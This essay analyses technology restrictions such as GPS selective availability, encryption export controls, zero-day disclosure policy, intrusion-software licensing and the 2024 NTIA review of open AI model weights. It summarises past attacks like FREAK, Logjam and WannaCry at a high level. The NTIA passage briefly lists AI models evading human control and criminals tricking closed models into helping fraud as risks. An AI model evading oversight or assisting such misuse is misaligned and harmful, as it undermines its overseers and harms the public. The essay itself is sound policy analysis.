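Aviation Today's *The real reason selective availability was turned off* (2000) collected rival theories to the official explanation: that Washington wanted to undercut Europe's planned Galileo satellites, to strengthen its position at a radio-frequency conference opening the following week, or to help Vice President Gore's election campaign. Money denied that the conference was a motive, and a Commerce Department official said that foreign systems were "not really a driver". The theories may explain why the announcement came in May rather than in the autumn, when the joint staff's recommendation was due to go to the president and Congress, but not why Congress and the White House had made regional denial the condition four years earlier.

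The government kept the ability to turn the errors back on, so makers of aviation equipment expected to have to design and certify software against errors that no satellite was broadcasting. In 2007 an advisory board chaired by James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, complained that plans to build this ability into the next generation of satellites caused mistrust abroad, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ditch Selective Degradation*. That September President Bush accepted the Pentagon's recommendation to stop buying satellites with the feature, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007).

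### What the government still restricts

Only the armed forces and approved allies can use the encrypted military signals, as before. The National Research Council's committee wanted to end Selective Availability but keep this encryption, because it forces an enemy to use the public frequency, which American forces can jam, and makes it harder to fool a military receiver with a fake signal. Encryption also held up much better than the deliberate errors, because a correction station can measure an error but cannot supply the key to a code. Now that the public signal is accurate, civilians lose little by being shut out of the military ones.

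The other restriction is on receivers. Until 1991 American firms needed an individual licence for most GPS exports. The Commerce Department then dropped that requirement for ordinary civilian receivers, but exporters still face limits on receivers that work at the speeds and accelerations of a ballistic missile, under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an international agreement on missile exports. Hikers and taxi firms don't need such receivers, so L is small. The control also guards against missiles that would benefit from the basic signal, which Selective Availability never withheld. It cannot stop a country from building its own receivers, and McLaughlin noted that India and South Africa were already making military models.

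McNeff, who worked on GPS policy at the Pentagon in the 1990s, argues in *GPS and GNSS* that the whole approach was too trusting because civil authorities concentrated on peaceful uses and let satellite navigation spread "virtually without constraint", like the internet. Countries that once looked like partners have become threats, and people who depend on the signals now have to add protection after the fact. This is a serious drawback of openness, but most of it comes from how many people rely on GPS, and a less accurate signal would have reduced it only by making GPS less worth relying on.

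### Was it a useful interim measure?

Porteous and Kaplan argue for restricting a technology while it is new, and they base their case on Selective Availability. They call it an "interim pacing solution" rather than a failure, even though engineers found ways around it.

The timing partly supports them. In 1995 the National Research Council judged American countermeasures against hostile GPS use inadequate, so an accurate signal in 1990 would have arrived before any good way of blocking it. But the restriction ran for six years before the government added a deadline, a duty to build a replacement and a yearly review in 1996. By then correction stations had spread. The evidence that Selective Availability prevented much harm in the meantime is also thin, given the RAND missile figures and the Pentagon's decision to turn it off during operations in the Gulf and Haiti.

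The National Research Council's committee wanted the errors set to zero immediately, with the president keeping the power to restore them for three years. The Pentagon objected that once civilians depended on an accurate signal, any president would find it hard to take away. The government did not restore the errors after the attacks of September 2001 or for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. That fits the Pentagon's prediction, but regional denial may also have made the errors unnecessary.

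A more basic objection is that one government owned the whole system. The Pentagon could degrade the signal for everyone without licensing a single user, so enforcement cost almost nothing. It could end the policy with what Money called "essentially a software fix", and until 2007 it planned satellites that could bring the errors back. It also controlled the forces that would jam the signal, so it could test jamming as a replacement before giving up the restriction. Porteous and Kaplan accept that AI has no comparable single owner.

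The Pentagon's control of every satellite did not stop people from correcting the weakened signal, though. Anyone with a receiver at a surveyed point could measure the errors, and within about six years the U.S. Coast Guard was broadcasting corrections for free. A government that does not own the technology should expect a restriction to lose its effect at least as fast. It can still set a deadline and pay for a replacement, but if the replacement fails, it may have no way to restore the restriction, especially when people can copy the technology.

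## Encryption software: export controls that copying defeated

Until the late 1990s, American export law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and the government feared that hostile states, terrorists and criminals would use American products to hide their messages from its surveillance. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but a company needed a licence to sell a strong product abroad. Unlike GPS, encryption had no single owner. Researchers published the mathematics, and anyone with a copy of a program could make more copies for free.

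### What exporters had to do

The State Department controlled nearly all encryption under the Arms Export Control Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Exporters had to register with the government and get a licence before shipping anything. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, advised on how sensitive each product was and who would use it. Courts could not review the decision to class a product as a weapon. Giving encryption software or technical data to a foreigner also counted as an export, so a cryptographer who discussed new work at an American conference risked penalties if foreigners were in the audience.

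The State Department generally let companies export commercial products with 40-bit keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and a computer testing a million a second would try them all in 13 days. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the same computer would need about 2,300 years to try all the 56-bit keys of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's own standard for unclassified data. The department allowed some DES exports, mainly to banks and to foreign firms under American control.

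### Spare keys for the police

The Clinton administration wanted people to have strong encryption while still letting the government read their communications. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release the halves to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the government's access and keep the encryption. The chip had few buyers outside government.

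Officials then promoted key recovery, in which a third party keeps a spare key. From late 1996 a company could export encryption of any strength if the product had key recovery. It could also export 56-bit products without key recovery for two years if it agreed to develop a recovery system. Clinton also moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department and gave the Justice Department a vote on export decisions.

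The National Research Council had reached a different view that year in a report requested by Congress. Its committee, chaired by a former deputy secretary of state, wanted the government to allow DES exports and relax the other controls gradually without ending them. The committee judged that widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and that "its advantages, on balance, outweigh the disadvantages" (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*).

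### Could foreigners get it elsewhere?

The marginal risk of letting an American company export encryption depends on what its foreign customers could otherwise get. The Code of Federal Regulations sets four conditions for this foreign availability. The buyer's country must actually be able to obtain the item, the source must be outside the United States, the quality must be comparable, and the quantity must be large enough to make the American control ineffective. If the Commerce Department finds that an item meets all four, it can remove the control or try to persuade the other supplying countries to restrict the item too. The president can keep the control anyway, but must then negotiate with those countries.

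A 1988 amendment barred the government from keeping national security controls that no other country shared, unless it had determined that the item was not available abroad, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). The arms export law that covered encryption had no such rule. Moving encryption to the Commerce Department would have made the rule apply, so President Clinton exempted encryption in the order that set the terms of the move, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996). He declared that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" elsewhere, and that the government could not discuss the evidence in public or in court without revealing secrets. Encryption items that moved in 1996 are still exempt from mandatory review of foreign availability.

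Industry and its allies responded by counting foreign encryption products. A survey that ended in December 1997 found 656 from 29 countries. Hoffman and colleagues updated it in 1999, with funding from Americans for Computer Privacy, and found 805 from 35 countries. At least 167 used methods stronger than DES, such as the Swiss cipher IDEA, which has a 128-bit key. They judged foreign products to be as good as American ones on average. Wolfe, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the availability of foreign products made the controls futile.

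Schneier repeated the exercise during a later dispute over whether governments should require a way into encrypted products. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found 865 products, of which 546 came from outside the United States, and 44% of those 546 were free.

These counts show that a determined buyer could find strong encryption, but they are weak evidence of how many people did. In 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were weaker than advertised. The Commerce Department argued in 2001 that controls could be "very effective" because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography and most countries able to make advanced products shared American security concerns. In December 1998 the Wassenaar countries had agreed to start reviewing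 exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits.

The two sides were partly measuring different things. Suppose 90 of every 100 people an intelligence agency wants to monitor use whatever came with their computer, and the other ten look for something stronger. Controls on American products keep the 90 people's communications readable. But if the ten are the spies and organised criminals responsible for nine-tenths of the harm, the controls prevent only a tenth of it, so e in the decision rule is 0.1 rather than 0.9. Schneier and colleagues make a similar argument, though they offer no data on how many serious criminals switch.

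### What honest users lost

Officials recognised the benefit of open access. Clinton's November 1996 memorandum cited the growing use of encryption to protect private data and the importance of the encryption market to the American economy (White House, 1996). Businesses needed encryption to take payments, run online banking and connect offices over the internet.

The clearest commercial loss was in banking. German banks could not get strong encryption in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft, so they bought it from Brokat, a German start-up. By 1998 Brokat had half of the European internet banking market, according to a committee that advised the US government on encryption exports. Encryption brought in at most 10% of Brokat's revenue, because the company used it to win customers for its other banking software. One company's success is not enough to estimate L for the whole economy, and the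 committee thought export controls were only one of the factors deciding who succeeded.

Controls like these can create the foreign supply that defeats them. The errors the Pentagon added to the GPS signal encouraged people to build correction stations, and the limits on American encryption created a market for Brokat's products. Foreign competitors told customers that American products came with red tape and weak encryption. Some foreign governments and security firms claimed that all American encryption products had a back door for Washington, and the push for key recovery made that claim easier to believe.

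Another harm came to light in 2015. The 1990s rules had also limited public keys, which a browser and a website use to agree on a secret key, to 512 bits in exported software. Engineers built weak "export" modes into the protocol that protects web connections so that American and exported software could communicate. Many websites still supported these modes 15 years after the government had stopped requiring them.

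Researchers found two ways to exploit export-grade encryption. In the FREAK attack, an attacker who could tamper with a victim's connection asked the website for a 512-bit key, and faulty browsers accepted it even though they had asked for a strong one. The attacker could then break the key in hours with about $100 of rented computing. The Logjam attack used a flaw in the protocol itself to make a connection use a 512-bit version of another key-agreement method. Many websites used the same numbers for this method, so after about a week of preparation an attacker could break individual connections in about a minute.

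Nobody knows how much damage attackers did with the two flaws before browser makers and websites fixed them. Americans were exposed too, although the rules had never limited what they could use at home. L in the decision rule is a yearly loss that ends when the restriction ends, so an analyst using the rule in 1996 would have left out this later harm.

### How the controls came apart

The government relaxed the controls in steps, usually keeping a one-time technical review of each product.

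| Date | What companies could export |
|---|---|
| Late 1996 | Any key length with key recovery; 56-bit keys without it, if the maker agreed to develop it |
| May 1997 | Any key length in products designed for financial transactions |
| 1998 | 56-bit keys with no promise of key recovery, except to embargoed countries and state supporters of terrorism; longer keys for insurers, health users, online merchants and American companies' subsidiaries |
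| January 2000 | Any key length to private users in all but seven countries; retail products to foreign governments as well |
| October 2000 | Simpler rules for 23 countries, including the EU's members, with government buyers mostly treated like others |

A House bill to free most encryption exports gained 258 co-sponsors, more than half of the chamber. It would have required the government to permit exports where comparable foreign products were on sale without effective restrictions. Two committees rewrote it to allow strict controls, and it never reached a vote. Hoffman's survey reached Congress in June 1999, three months before the administration announced its largest relaxation of the controls. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* credits Hoffman's survey with "arguably" leading to changes, though the university hosted that research.

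The government was also at risk of losing in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the human-readable source code of his encryption program. He argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint because it made him get official permission before he could speak. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadlines, and no duty to defend a refusal before a judge. The dissenting judge replied that the overwhelming majority of people use encryption code to protect their messages, and very few use it to express ideas.

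The court withdrew that ruling in September 1999 to rehear the case, and the Commerce Department issued looser rules before the rehearing took place. In February 2000 the department told Bernstein he could post his code online. In April 2000 another appeals court held that source code was protected speech, in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor. It added that any limits on it would require proof that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the regulation would reduce them. Under the decision rule, the government would have to produce evidence for both H and e.

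The courts demanded less of the government when they treated export controls as foreign policy. The State Department had let Philip Karn export a book containing encryption source code but not a diskette with the same code. Karn argued that the code was already widely available abroad. The district judge declined to consider this because the president had decided that the spread of encryption was harmful.

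### What the police did instead

Officials had warned that strong encryption would deprive them of evidence, and they wanted secret access to messages in real time. When the administration gave up its main key recovery requirement in 1998, it announced a technical support centre, run by the FBI, to help federal, state and local police deal with encryption. In 1999 Clinton also proposed a law to govern how investigators obtained and used keys under court order. Both measures were forms of supply-chain mitigation.

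People still dispute whether police can get enough evidence by other means. In 2014 James Comey, then FBI director, warned in a speech that the police were "going dark". Schneier and colleagues cite a 2016 Harvard report which argued that this was the wrong metaphor because many other routes for surveillance remained, including records of who contacted whom, unencrypted copies held by online services, and devices that record their surroundings. Also in 2016, after an outside party found a way into a dead attacker's iPhone, the FBI dropped its legal fight to make Apple unlock it.

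Breaking into one phone at a time suits an investigation with a known suspect, but it helps much less when an agency is searching huge volumes of foreign traffic for people it has never heard of. So m may be fairly high for police work and low for mass interception, where the NSA had the most to lose. Outsiders cannot check the estimate for mass interception because the evidence is secret.

### What remains under control

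Encryption is still on the Commerce Department's control list. Until 2021, anyone publishing encryption source code had to notify the department by email. The department then dropped this requirement for most public code and expected 80% fewer notices, according to Sidley (2021). Publishers must still notify it if their code uses non-standard cryptography, meaning proprietary or unpublished methods. Wilson Sonsini noted that the 2021 changes did not loosen the rules for more specialised commercial products.

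Under the U.S. Code, an exporter still needs a licence to send controlled items to a government that repeatedly supports terrorism if the items could significantly strengthen its military or help it support terrorists. This can stop an American company from signing a contract or providing technical support, but it cannot stop someone in such a country from downloading public code through a server elsewhere. Notification only requires people to email the government about what they are publishing, so it does not block anyone either.

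The 2018 Export Control Reform Act brought foreign availability into current law. In the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* (2019), Congress declared that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are generally less effective and should be limited to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests. The Act also requires a process for assessing foreign equivalents, but the government need not drop a control when it finds them.

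### One copy is enough

Controls on machines also fail when foreign suppliers catch up, but more slowly. In July 2014 an American industry association told the Commerce Department that China could already make a type of machine that etches patterns into computer chips. Officials visited a Chinese manufacturer and a factory using one of its machines. In February 2015 the department ruled that the control had become ineffective, according to the Federal Register (2015), and in May it made the machines eligible for a licence exception. Until China had a working producer, the control could limit how many machines Chinese factories got.

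Smuggling doesn't end such a control either. Between October 2024 and May 2025, one network smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). US authorities then stopped further deliveries by breaking up the network, and each chip that had got through could serve only its new owner.

For software, a single copy is enough to meet the legal test's "sufficient quantity". The price of a machine or chip rises when supply is short, so even a control that some buyers evade makes attackers pay more. Once a program is on a foreign server, the next user can get it for almost nothing. Punishing a program's developers may not remove it either. After the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt stopped work in 2014, teams in France, Germany and Tanzania continued with their own versions. Companies can also move abroad. Silent Circle, which sold encrypted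 communications, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland that year.

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that the 1990s controls failed because encryption software could be copied, and that open-weight AI models raise the same problem. Closed models differ because a developer can withdraw them, as Anthropic did after the US order of June 2026.

### Was delay the aim?

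The controls look more successful if their purpose was to slow the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the administration used export rules to influence what Americans could buy, since most companies did not want to pay for separate domestic and export versions. Banisar argues in *Stopping Science* that the government had tried since the Second World War to limit public cryptography so that it could monitor communications anywhere. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, a survey by civil liberties groups opposed to the controls, called them "the most powerful obstacle" to the spread of encryption. The 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found that the controls might have discouraged American software makers from improving security.

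How long the controls delayed strong encryption is hard to estimate, because nobody can observe how quickly companies would have adopted it without them. People could download encryption programs from foreign servers, but that did not put strong encryption into the browser most people used, and the companies that sold browsers obeyed the law. For ordinary traffic, e was probably well above zero until 2000.

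That success had a serious drawback, because the messages that the controls kept readable belonged mostly to people who had done nothing wrong, and thieves could read them too. Unlike a ban on ninja swords, which takes little from cooks, the 40-bit limit helped the NSA only to the extent that it made honest users less secure. The government also gained little from the delay. The Pentagon had used the last years of degraded GPS to test jamming, which then replaced the restriction, but the Clinton administration used its delay to pursue key recovery, which customers distrusted, and dropped the main key recovery requirement before the controls ended.

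## Zero-day exploits: disclosure, government stockpiles and export licences

The FBI declined to tell Apple how the outside party had opened the dead attacker's iPhone in 2016, saying it had bought the use of a tool but not the technical details. Such tools usually rely on a zero-day exploit, a working attack on a software flaw that the vendor does not know of or has not yet fixed. Spies and police use these exploits to read encrypted messages, criminals use them to steal, and some security testers use them to find out whether a client could withstand a skilled attacker. Nobody can patch a flaw they don't know about, so much of the policy is about who learns of a flaw and when.

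### From discovery to patch

Researchers who want a flaw fixed usually tell the vendor privately, wait for a patch, and then publish the details so that others can check the fix and look for similar mistakes. Most set a deadline, because otherwise the vendor could ignore the flaw for as long as it stayed secret.

The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. In 2020 it gave vendors a full 90 days before publishing a flaw, hoping they would patch it early and leave users time to install the fix. Vendors did not speed up, and complained that the team was publishing details and exploits before most users had updated. So in 2021 Project Zero began waiting another 30 days after a patch before publishing details, according to The Verge's *Google Project Zero will give a 30-day grace period*. Some patches take longer to reach users,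 because a supplier may fix a component months before the device makers that use it pass on the fix. To shorten that delay, Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would name the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw, while keeping the technical details private.

Delays in installing patches can do great damage. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a Windows flaw that the NSA had reportedly exploited for years. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's exploit, and in May criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which locked computers in about 150 countries. Most of the victims could have installed the patch two months earlier.

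In the decision rule, supply-chain mitigation (m) is low while the vendor is unaware of the flaw. Monitoring may still catch some intruders, but nobody can supply a fix. Once there is a patch, m rises as users install it. The residual risk from an attacker who already has the exploit is therefore highest before disclosure and falls as the patch spreads.

Total harm may not fall so smoothly, because a patch also shows other attackers where the flaw was. In 2026 one group exploited a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups did so within seven. But Google's threat analysts saw attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed that year, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

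### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw

American agencies find and buy security flaws, which they can either disclose to the vendor or keep for their own operations. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets the rules for this choice. The White House published this charter amid anger over criminals' use of stolen government hacking tools in large attacks, The Washington Times (2017) reported. The charter was the first public account of how the process worked.

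Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board: the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce departments, the CIA, the Office of Management and Budget, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, runs the secretariat. An agency that learns of a new flaw must submit it, and the others have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. If the board can't agree, it votes, and an agency that disagrees with the result can take the case to the National Security Council. Every year, the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret. It can tell users how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

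The charter makes disclosure the default unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. Its criteria closely match the three questions. Disclosure is the restriction here because the resulting patch takes the exploit away from everyone, including the government.

| What the board weighs | Place in the decision rule |
|---|---|
| How many people use the product, how badly an attacker could hurt them, and how likely others are to learn of the flaw | Marginal risk of keeping the flaw secret (H) |
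| Whether users can protect themselves without a patch | Supply-chain mitigation (m) |
| Whether the vendor will write a patch and users will install it | Share of the harm that disclosure prevents (e) |
| The flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations, and whether other methods would do | Benefit lost by disclosing (L) |

The board also considers whether the information revealed by a patch would help attackers more than the patch would protect users. If few people installed the patch, e could be negative. The board weighs relations with companies and allies too, since both may be angry to learn that the US government knew of a flaw and did not disclose it.

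The charter doesn't say how much weight each consideration carries, and the decisions are secret. The intelligence director's office has said that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many it kept. Agencies can also hold flaws outside the process if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement with the seller. The FBI's arrangement over the iPhone similarly kept a flaw out of the process.

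### China's reporting rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies in the country to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, which gives the state early knowledge of nearly every flaw they find. Researchers may not pass unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor, or publish tools made for exploiting flaws. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the firm had reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, to its American maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

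The rule could help defenders if the ministry used the reports to warn users. But the reports arrive before most patches exist, when m is lowest and an exploit is most useful. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced a route from the ministry's database to organisations that work with China's intelligence service.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires companies to notify the authorities within 24 hours, but only about flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to Skadden's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). A leak from that system would add less risk, because at least one attacker already has the exploit.

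### How often others find the same flaw

If the NSA keeps a flaw secret, the secrecy harms the public, beyond whatever the NSA does with the flaw, only if someone else finds it or steals the exploit. The main component of H is therefore the chance each year that a criminal or a foreign intelligence service finds the same flaw and attacks people whom a patch would have protected.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used the records of a private group of exploit developers to estimate how often outsiders find and disclose the same flaws. The records covered more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and over half of the flaws were still unknown to the public. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average after the group found the flaw, though a quarter lasted less than 18 months. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of the flaws in a typical year, 0.87% in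 a typical 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years.

A hypothetical flaw would let criminals do $200 million of damage a year if they found it. With a 5.7% chance that they find it, the expected harm, H, is $11.4 million a year. If existing defences stop a quarter of that and a patch would reach 80% of users, disclosure prevents about $7 million of harm a year. The board should keep the flaw secret only if doing so is worth more than that to the government.

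The estimate is sensitive to the rate, and RAND's two main figures imply different rates. If exploits expired at a constant rate, an average life of 6.9 years would mean losing about 13% a year, more than double the 5.7%. At 13%, disclosure prevents about $16 million. The 5.7% is a median across one-year periods, and the rate varied a great deal between them.

Other estimates of the rediscovery rate are higher. In 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated from about 4,300 publicly reported flaws that independent finders rediscovered 15% to 20% within a year. Ablon and Bogart suggested that private exploit developers look for different flaws from public researchers and use different methods, which could explain part of the gap. An exploit seller put the average life of an exploit closer to one year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More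 Than One Group, Study Finds*. In RAND's data, exploits that the group had bought from outsiders had an average life of 1.4 years.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raised the more basic problem that the study counted flaws that became public. Critics of stockpiling worry most about foreign services that find the same flaws and also keep them secret, which outsiders cannot observe.

The rate also doesn't account for different flaws in the same product. Ablon and Bogart thought that a serious attacker could always get an affordable zero-day exploit for almost any target. If so, patching one flaw protects users only modestly, because attackers can use another. But a stolen exploit still saves attackers work, and WannaCry's makers might never have found the flaw they used on their own.

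### What AI has done to the rate

AI models can now find software flaws in large numbers. *SoK* (2026), a review of the research, concluded that AI agents can find, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human help. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers, according to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Other people run similar tools on the same code, so they tend to find the same flaws.

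Much of the evidence comes from people who receive vulnerability reports. Google's *Expanding Transparency* put duplicate reports to the company's bug bounty programme at 15 times their 2023 level, but this is not a rediscovery rate, because total reports have probably grown too. Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, complained in May 2026 that many researchers were sending the same bugs to a private list where they could not see each other's reports. He called bugs found by AI "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*.

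Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Another researcher arranged five days of secrecy so that Linux distributors could prepare patches together, but others who had found the same type of flaw published it within hours. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reported that attackers were using it within a day.

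Two experiments tested rediscovery directly. In one, *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) took 95 flaws that their employer, the security firm AISLE, had already found with AI in eight software projects. They gave ten cheap models the vulnerable code and told them which files to examine. The best model found 65 of the flaws in four attempts, and the ten models together found 85. The best model found all 24 flaws in JavaScript but only 28 of the 45 in C, the language of much basic internet software.

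*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave a much lower figure. It tested three models on six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model, and also told the models where to look. The best model found two of the six, and another found none. The sample is tiny, and the results suggest that some flaws are much easier to rediscover than others. Neither experiment gives a yearly rate, which also depends on how many people are searching the same code.

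If AI raised the rate to 50% a year, H in the invented case would be $100 million, and disclosure would prevent $60 million of harm instead of about $7 million. The government would also gain less from keeping the flaw secret, because the exploit would stop working sooner. Both changes favour disclosure. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) call for changes to the American process because they expect AI to find many more flaws. Daniel oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator.

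Researchers are already shortening their disclosure deadlines. Project Zero now publishes after 90 days whether or not a patch exists, and will cut that to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Help Net Security, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, 2026). From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with possible extensions (Anthropic, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*). Under the Linux kernel's new rules, AI-found flaws go through the public process with no period of secrecy (Rudra, *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, 2026).

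Shorter deadlines help only if someone can write the patches. By early November, maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported, about one in eight, although many of the reports were probably recent. Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change in deadlines would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

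The US government has set up a voluntary clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to check AI-found flaws, remove duplicates and speed up patching (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). Experts said the government's promises were overblown but the project could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

### Export licences for intrusion software

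Governments have also tried to control the trade in attack tools. In December 2013 the Wassenaar countries added items related to "intrusion software" to their list of controlled goods, after reports that European firms had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The control covered the systems that create, deliver or command such software and the know-how for developing it, but not the software itself, partly so that victims could send samples abroad for analysis.

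The know-how clause caused most of the trouble. A researcher who explains a flaw to a foreign vendor may have to explain how to exploit it. In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with a presumption of refusal for products that could use zero-day exploits. Security companies and researchers objected that they would need licences to report flaws abroad, test a client's foreign offices or discuss a flaw with foreign colleagues. In the decision rule, L was very large, and much of it was the loss of the mitigation these researchers provide.

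The department did not adopt the draft. The United States renegotiated with the other Wassenaar countries, and in December 2017 they exempted know-how shared to disclose flaws or respond to attacks. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped negotiate that change, still cites the episode as a warning. She compared it with a 2026 dispute over restrictions on AI models, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber.

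The Commerce Department issued a narrower rule in October 2021. Its licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, lets companies send controlled tools to most countries without a licence. They still need one for many government customers in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The exception does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will break into systems without permission.

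This keeps L much smaller, but Microsoft complained that a company working with a foreign researcher may not know whether that person is acting for a government. The rule may also prevent little harm. NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the Pegasus spyware, had export licences from its own government, so the sales that caused the worst scandals were legal. Buyers that American firms refuse may also find other sellers, and RAND's view that affordable exploits are always available suggests that many will.

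The Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France began in 2024, targets government buyers. More than twenty governments backed its code of practice in April 2025. They agreed to supervise their own use of commercial hacking tools, buy responsibly, and hold irresponsible sellers to account. The code is voluntary and has no penalties. It recognises that hacking tools have legitimate uses, but each government decides which security-testing companies and researchers to protect from its controls.

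### Should researchers publish working exploits?

Defenders need attack tools for ordinary work. An administrator can use a working exploit to check that a patch works, and a security firm can study it to write software that detects it. Maintainers also want proof that a flaw is real, and the Linux kernel's rules require reports of AI-found flaws to include a tested way to reproduce the problem. Brian Williamson, writing for the think tank CEPA, quotes the security expert Anne Neuberger: "the first steps of either exploiting or defending a network look exactly the same." He concludes that restrictions would at best delay determined attackers and could leave defenders worse equipped.

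Researchers can meet much of this need by sending the exploit privately to the vendor. The dispute is about publishing it, especially before most users have installed the patch. In April 2026 researchers published a Linux flaw called Copy Fail along with a short working exploit, and Iranian attackers were using the flaw within days.

Google's threat analysts provide the best recent numbers, though these do not isolate the effect of published exploits. The analysts counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from 8 to 11 for zero-day flaws and, by subtraction, from about 3 to about 7 for flaws that were already public. The analysts thought attackers might be using AI to build exploits from patches, announcements and published demonstration code. The number of disclosed flaws also doubled between January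 and August, so attackers had more to choose from.

Even if researchers withhold their exploits, attackers can work from the patch. Anand used a language model to build a working exploit from a published fix in 30 minutes, a job that he said used to take experts days. Project Zero now assumes, as a rough model, that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as the patch appears. It no longer waits 30 days after a patch to publish the details, because keeping them private gives users a false sense of safety. Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days before publishing full details, to give users time to install the patch.

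As AI gets better at building exploits from patches, the case for waiting to publish exploit code weakens. The marginal risk of publishing falls because attackers no longer need the researcher's version, but the benefit also falls because defenders can build their own test just as quickly. Withholding exploits would then mainly slow down attackers who have neither the skill nor the AI tools to build one. Against other attackers, how fast users install the patch would matter most.

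## The 2024 US decision not to restrict open model weights

In October 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department what to do about the weights of powerful AI models, which, like encryption software, are files that anyone can copy. When the department loosened its controls on encryption, strong programs were already on foreign servers. The most worrying AI models did not exist yet, so the government could have restricted their weights before anyone copied them. In July 2024 the department advised against restricting open weights, but told the government to watch for signs that restrictions were needed.

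### How NTIA defined marginal risk

Biden's executive order defined "dual-use foundation models" as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments and published its conclusions in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

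NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open models than with closed models. It also had to be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines and smaller AI models. Finally, future releases had to add to the risk from open models already public, because nobody can withdraw weights that people have downloaded.

Suppose a planned open model would help criminals commit 100 frauds a year. Without it, they could still commit 60 with search engines and ordinary software, 25 by tricking a closed model into helping, and 10 with open models already public. Under NTIA's definition, the new model's marginal risk is the remaining five. NTIA treated benefits the same way, so a firm that could get equal results from a closed model gets no marginal benefit from an open one.

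This definition suited Biden's question, which was whether open models needed their own rules. It leaves out the 25 frauds that criminals could commit with a closed model, though a rule covering both kinds of model might prevent those too. NTIA recognised the danger, and said its approach did not mean it was always "wise to distribute an unsafe open model" when equally unsafe systems already existed.

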